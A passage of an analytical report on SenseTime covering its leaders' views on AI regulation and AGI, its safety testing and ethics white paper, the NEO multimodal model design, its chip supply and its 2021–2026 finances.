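SenseTime says it also advised Indonesia on its national AI roadmap and ethics guidelines. In July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, the company signed an agreement with Indonesian officials on AI ethics, education and innovation. Zhang Wang signed for SenseTime, together with Shi Jun, who runs its Asia-Pacific business. Shi's signature suggests that the company hoped to gain customers in Indonesia as well as influence.

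### What the leaders have said about regulation

In July 2021 Xu Li discussed ethics with Xue Lan. SenseTime lists the conversation under a title meaning that ethical governance gives AI more room to innovate. That November he spoke on governance at the Lingnan Forum, but the handbook does not include what he said. In his message for the 2024 sustainability report, he called good governance as important as technological innovation. In his statement in the 2025 annual report, he described a belief that technology should help people achieve things together "rather than merely replacing human roles". These sources concern how a company should behave and give little indication of which laws he would support.

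SenseTime's *日日新，思无邪* (2024), a white paper on the ethics of large models first released in July 2023, responds to an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a pause in giant AI experiments and described the leading laboratories as caught in an out-of-control race. Two SenseTime employees, Hu Zhengkun and Tian Feng, wrote the paper. Xu Li, Yang Fan and Xue Lan were on its editorial board, so they probably accepted its general position.

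The paper neither supports nor openly rejects a pause. It describes the past decade as two races, one in technology and one in governance, and considers both broadly healthy. SenseTime urged everyone to keep the two in balance and under control. It wanted policymakers to concentrate on risks that had already occurred or been observed, with clear minimum requirements on privacy, intellectual property, competition and the basic security of models. It also asked regulators in different countries to coordinate, partly to reduce the cost of working across borders, and called for more guidance and supervision of the media to prevent false information.

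This position suits a company that sells AI, because clear rules about known harms are easier to follow than open-ended ones. It is also sensible within limits, since regulators can study harms that have already happened. But it gives them little reason to act on dangers that nobody has observed yet, such as people losing control of much more capable systems. Those dangers were a large part of the reason for the letter.

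The 2022 report, the 2023 white paper and the 2025 handbook contain no statement on regulation or safety by Tang Xiao'ou, Wang Xiaogang or Xu Bing. The first two documents list Xu Li and Yang Fan as senior advisers, but not the other three. Those three had no visible part in any of these papers, though they may have given their views elsewhere.

### Safety promises and tests

SenseTime has supported two broad declarations, the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance and an initiative on human-centred AI that the business publisher Caixin and several partners launched in November 2024. SenseTime was among the initiative's first 25 members. The company has also been a deputy leader of the ethics working group in China's main AI industry alliance since January 2024. Neither the sustainability report's ethics chapter nor the 2025 handbook mentions a pledge to carry out particular safety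 tests or to hold back a model that fails them, so it is unclear whether SenseTime has signed any of the Chinese industry's more specific safety commitments.

SenseTime tested its first SenseNova models, which it released in April 2023. For the chatbot SenseChat, testers used leading questions to see whether it would give politically or ethically sensitive answers or reveal private information. They also reworded questions and added irrelevant hints to check that its answers stayed consistent. For the image generator, they entered prompts from the training data and looked for copies of the original pictures. The white paper describes no tests of whether the models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, or would deceive their users.

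SenseTime reported that the models handled risks well compared with the main competing models, but it gave no scores and would share the results only with selected parties, for security reasons. Security is a fair reason to withhold the exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, but a much weaker reason to withhold overall pass rates. The same paper includes plenty of figures on the safety tools that SenseTime offers to others. For example, its detector of faked images and video was more than 99% accurate on standard tests, and more than ten banks were already using its anti-forgery system.

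## The turn to SenseNova and the leaders' views on AGI

SenseTime released its first SenseNova models in April 2023, when its revenue was falling and many of its customers were paying late. Generative AI now brings in four-fifths of its revenue. Its losses have shrunk, and in the first half of 2026 it made its first profit since listing, but that profit depended on investment gains and the disposal of subsidiaries.

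Xu Li has committed SenseTime's research to models that learn language and images together. The company sees this as its route to AGI, but doesn't say in its recent reports when it expects to get there.

### Why a face-recognition company moved to large models

Revenue fell by 28% between 2021 and 2023 and passed its old level only in 2025, according to the five-year summary in SenseTime's annual report:

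| Year | Revenue (RMB billion) | Gross profit (RMB billion) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.70 | 3.28 | 70% |
| 2022 | 3.81 | 2.54 | 67% |
| 2023 | 3.41 | 1.50 | 44% |
| 2024 | 3.77 | 1.62 | 43% |
| 2025 | 5.01 | 2.06 | 41% |

Much of SenseTime's earlier revenue came from "smart city" projects, which supply computer vision to local authorities. These customers are slow to approve payments, and some have run short of money. At the end of 2024, customers owed the company RMB 6.97 billion, nearly two years' revenue, and more than half of that was over three years old. SenseTime had already set aside RMB 4.58 billion for debts that might never be paid.

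Large models offered SenseTime a way to end this dependence on public budgets. The company already had researchers who trained neural networks and a data centre to train them in. Generative AI brought in RMB 2.40 billion in 2024, or 63.7% of revenue, and RMB 3.63 billion in 2025, or 72.4%. Computer vision revenue grew by only 3% in 2025, to RMB 1.08 billion.

"Generative AI", however, includes computing services for customers who train and run models, as well as SenseTime's own models and applications. If all of the 37% of group revenue that came through the Lingang data centre companies counted as generative AI, it would make up about half of the category. The new business also earns less on each yuan of sales, which is why gross profit in 2025 was still RMB 1.2 billion below its 2021 level.

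### From the first SenseNova models to Loop-9B

SenseNova 5.0 followed in April 2024. SenseTime released V6 in April 2025 and called it China's first native multimodal general-purpose model. The company reports that V6 topped the SuperCLUE language ranking and the OpenCompass multimodal ranking. V6.5, released that July, could use images in the middle of its written reasoning. It still had a separate vision encoder with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so SenseTime was using "native" rather loosely. NEO, which the company open-sourced in December 2025, dropped the separate encoder.

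The 2026 models build on that design. SenseNova U1, which SenseTime released openly in April, interprets and generates images, and U1.5 added editing. 6.8-Flash-Lite followed in August. It is an agent meant to work through hundreds of steps over several hours, for example to gather data and turn it into a presentation.

SenseTime released the weights and code of Loop-9B on 17 November, as described in TechNode's *SenseTime releases open-weight Loop-9B model that reuses layers for deeper computation* (2026). The model has 32 layers but runs the middle ones twice, so it does the computation of 56 layers without needing the memory for them. A compressed version takes about 4.9 gigabytes. SenseTime says Loop-9B can compete with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a model three times its size, on selected tests of data analysis and agent work.

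Most of the evidence for these models' quality comes from the company. SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that U1.5-Lite scored 68.3 on a visual reasoning test, against 56.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But it also mentions Gemini 3.5 Flash, so Google already had a newer generation. SenseTime cites "third-party and customer evaluations" to claim that U1-Pro matches OpenAI's GPT Image 2, but doesn't name the evaluators. The latest outside ranking of a general SenseNova model in the annual report or the half-year results is SuperCLUE's from December 2025, which is too old to show where the company stands in late 2026.

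### How NEO differs from the usual design

Most models that handle both text and images have three parts. A vision encoder, already trained on pictures, turns an image into lists of numbers. A small connecting layer converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Developers train the parts separately and then have to align them. The encoder may also lose fine detail, which then never reaches the language model.

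*From Pixels to Words* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which Lin Dahua co-wrote, describes how NEO works without the encoder. Two small layers turn each square of 32 by 32 pixels into a token, the kind of unit the model also uses for a word or part of a word. Image and text tokens then pass through a single stack of layers.

Those layers do treat pictures and text differently. A text token can draw only on earlier tokens, because the model writes in order, while an image token can draw on every other token in its picture. Each image token also has a vertical and a horizontal position, in addition to its place in the sequence. In small training runs, the full design averaged 44.0 on ten tests, compared with 40.3 when image tokens could draw only on earlier tokens and 39.8 when every token had only a place in the sequence.

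The researchers built NEO from Qwen3, an existing Alibaba language model, and put new layers in front of it, twelve in the 2.2-billion-parameter version and six in the 9-billion one. They first trained the new parts to process images while keeping the original language model frozen, then trained everything together.

### Does it need only a tenth of the data?

SenseTime claims that NEO matches models of similar size with "only one-tenth the training data and computing power". By the paper's count, NEO used even less data, about 6% as much as a conventional model that Diao and colleagues built for comparison from Qwen3 and an existing vision encoder. NEO learned from 345 million image-text examples in its first stage, 40 million in the second and 4 million in the third. The paper lists more than 6 billion examples for the conventional model's first stage and the same numbers as NEO for the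 other two.

That comparison makes NEO look better than it should. The 6 billion examples appear to be the ones that trained the existing encoder, which other developers can reuse without training it again. Neither total includes the text used to train Qwen3. Some of NEO's captions also came from InternVL2-8B, a conventional model with its own encoder, so NEO was trained partly on the output of the kind of system it is supposed to replace. The paper compares amounts of data, which doesn't support the claim about computing power.

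The smaller NEO beat the conventional model on nine of 13 tests and tied on one, but the larger NEO lost on nine. On questions about infographics, the larger NEO scored 60.9 against 75.0. It even did worse than the smaller NEO on infographics and scanned documents, which the researchers attributed to their training data.

So the claim is fair for image data at the smaller size, but at the larger size NEO used less data and lost some quality. A follow-up paper with the same main title, *From Pixels to Words* (2026), reports that a newer version beats the original NEO at both sizes and competes with leading conventional models. Images full of text are still difficult for it.

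### SenseCore and Chinese chips

SenseCore serves four outside model developers as well as SenseTime's own models. Its capacity reached 48,000 petaflops by August 2026, up from 40,400 when the company announced its 2025 results. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. In July, SenseCore processed an average of 2.4 trillion tokens a day, about 22 times as many as a year earlier.

US export limits have given SenseTime a strong reason to make Chinese chips work. It has more than a dozen suppliers, including Huawei, Hygon and Cambricon. SenseTime says it trained Kairos, a model that predicts how physical scenes will change, entirely on Chinese hardware. The company says its tuning gets up to 2.5 times as much useful work out of common Chinese chips as the makers' baseline does. According to Caixin, it plans five Chinese clusters of more than 10,000 chips each.

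SenseTime probably still relies on foreign chips for some of the hardest work. In its half-year results, the company distinguishes "domestic" from "advanced" compute and says the memory and connections of the advanced compute tripled the speed of training agents on long inputs. It does not name the advanced chips or say how much of SenseCore's capacity they provide.

### The 1+X companies

Under the 1+X structure, announced in December 2024, SenseTime keeps large models, computing and computer vision in the core company. Businesses such as driving, chips, healthcare and robotics raise their own money. They include Sunrise (曦望), the chip company that Xu Bing now chairs, and Ace Robotics (大晓机器人), which develops Kairos with SenseTime and closed a new funding round in the first half of 2026.

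The structure lets outside investors pay for expensive research. Once SenseTime no longer controls a business, it also stops including that business's revenue and costs in its accounts and can book a gain on the disposal. SenseTime removed the driving business from its accounts this way in August 2025.

SenseTime still bears part of the losses through the stakes it keeps. Its share of losses at companies it partly owns rose from RMB 4 million in 2024 to 221 million in 2025, and to 270 million in the first half of 2026. Some of these companies may also have become customers, since related parties' trade debts to SenseTime rose from RMB 14 million to 369 million during 2025.

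### Whether the finances have turned around

SenseTime's loss more than halved in 2025, but the result includes RMB 1.31 billion of gains from disposing of subsidiaries and associates. The company's adjusted loss of RMB 1.96 billion excludes changes in the value of investments but still includes those gains.

A simpler test is to subtract everything the company reports as "other gains", which are mostly disposals and revalued investments. The figures below are in RMB billion and ignore tax:

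| Period | Revenue | Reported result | Other gains | Result without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.77 | −4.31 | 0.54 | −4.85 |
| 2025 | 5.01 | −1.78 | 1.92 | −3.70 |
| First half of 2025 | 2.36 | −1.49 | 0.64 | −2.13 |
| First half of 2026 | 2.91 | +0.62 | 2.13 | −1.51 |

The reported loss fell by 59% in 2025, while the loss on this measure fell by 24%. It fell by another 29% in the first half of 2026, when SenseTime lost about RMB 1.5 billion on this measure but reported a profit of RMB 617 million. According to The Standard's *Chinas SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing* (2026), a rally in AI-related assets helped to cover operating losses. About RMB 1.25 billion of the gains came from investments that SenseTime had not sold.

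SenseTime's underlying business improved in the first half of 2026. Gross profit rose by a third, and research spending fell by 17%, mainly because of lower staff costs. Revenue that recurs under existing contracts more than doubled to RMB 1.14 billion, or 39% of total revenue.

SenseTime's cash flow is more mixed. Its operations used RMB 3.93 billion in cash in 2024 and only 0.30 billion in 2025, which is the best evidence for a turnaround. But they used another RMB 764 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the same months of 2025, according to *商汤的6亿利润，从哪来？*, an analysis on 钛媒体, the Chinese edition of TMTPost. The amount customers owed SenseTime rose by nearly a fifth in those six months, Caixin reported. RMB 3.26 billion of that debt was more than three years old, barely less than at the end of 2025, so the company is still burdened by unpaid bills from its old smart city business.

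SenseTime had about RMB 13 billion in cash and term deposits in mid-2026, which gives it time to fix this. The harder problem is making generative AI revenue cover its computing costs. Growth in that business slowed from 73% in the first half of 2025 to 28% a year later, while data centre operating and depreciation costs roughly tripled. SenseTime doesn't publish a separate profit margin for generative AI, so, as 钛媒体 points out, outsiders cannot tell whether it makes money.

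### What the leaders say about AGI

In its half-year results, SenseTime gives its own definition of AGI, which in the long term must also understand three-dimensional space and the laws of physics, perceive its surroundings, predict changes and interact continuously. The company calls this goal "Physical AGI". The definition includes no test for having reached it and no target date.

The board issued that document, so Xu Li, Wang Xiaogang and Lin Dahua share responsibility for the definition. Xu Bing had already left the board. Neither the half-year results nor the business review in the 2025 annual report contains a personal definition or forecast from any of the four. Lin's work on NEO shows which technical route he favours, but the NEO paper is about models that read images and text and contains no forecast about AGI.

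Xu Li has said the most about the route to AGI, and his emphasis has changed. In 2024 he stressed scaling, the pattern in which models improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters. When SenseTime announced its 2025 results, he called the deep integration of language and vision "the most effective path to pushing the boundaries of artificial intelligence". According to the annual report, the usual multimodal designs had obvious limits.

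He is still pursuing scaling, since he also said the company was exploring a new "Scaling Law" for multimodal models. The change makes commercial sense for a company with long experience in vision and much less money than the largest AI developers. There is little evidence for such a law, though. The larger NEO model beat the smaller one on 11 of 13 tests, which is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to establish a law.

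A serious objection to this route is that although a robot or a general assistant may well need to see, one network doesn't necessarily have to learn vision and language together. A conventional model can see too, and its developers can improve the encoder and the language model separately. In the NEO paper, the conventional model did better on most tests at the larger size. SenseTime could be using scarce computing power to teach its models what a ready-made encoder already does.

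Diao and colleagues reply that more and better training data would close the gap, and the 2026 follow-up partly supports them. SenseTime also argues that joining separate models loses information between understanding a picture and producing one, a problem that a better encoder alone would not solve. This argument is stronger for generating and editing images than for reasoning in general. Comparing both designs at much larger sizes, with equal data and computing power, would do much to settle the question.

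### AI and human growth

Xu Li says more about AI's effect on people than about AGI. On 31 December 2025 he gave a speech on CCTV Finance, the state broadcaster's business channel, and SenseTime published the text. He described AI as a companion that extends what people can do. He argued that because large models already hold humanity's average knowledge, learning should be less about memorising facts and more about new ways of thinking. He wanted children to form habits suited to AI early, since habits are hard to change later.

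His examples were a teacher who turned pupils' essays into videos and a ten-year-old who made a simple game in minutes. Both used SenseTime products. These examples show that AI can help children make things they could not have made alone, but not that the children learned more.

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xu Li said that China's AI companies had gone especially far in cutting costs so that everyone could use AI. CCTV Finance (央视财经) also quotes him in *中国企业投身AI普惠徐立谈让所有人都能用上AI* (2026) as saying that AI's purpose is to strengthen people's abilities, not to replace them. In remarks covered by Securities Times (证券时报) in *商汤科技董事长兼CEO徐立：好的AI产品既扩展人的能力 更促进成长*, he said that a good AI product should help its users grow and not make them dependent.

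That is a demanding standard, and SenseTime's published figures don't measure it. The company reports how many people use its products and for how long. Users of its video tool Seko, for example, average more than an hour a day on it, which could be a sign of either growth or dependence.

Xu Li accepts that AI will take over some jobs, especially routine ones that involve moving information between computer systems. He expects new occupations to make up for the losses, and cited World Economic Forum projections of 92 million jobs lost and 170 million created by 2030. Those projections also include the effects of other causes, such as ageing populations and the move to green energy, so they only weakly support a claim about AI alone.

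SenseTime's own workforce fell from 6,113 at the end of 2021 to 2,472 at the end of 2025, then grew to 2,668 by mid-2026, according to 钛媒体. Restructuring explains at least part of the fall, and the figures don't show how many of those jobs, if any, AI replaced.
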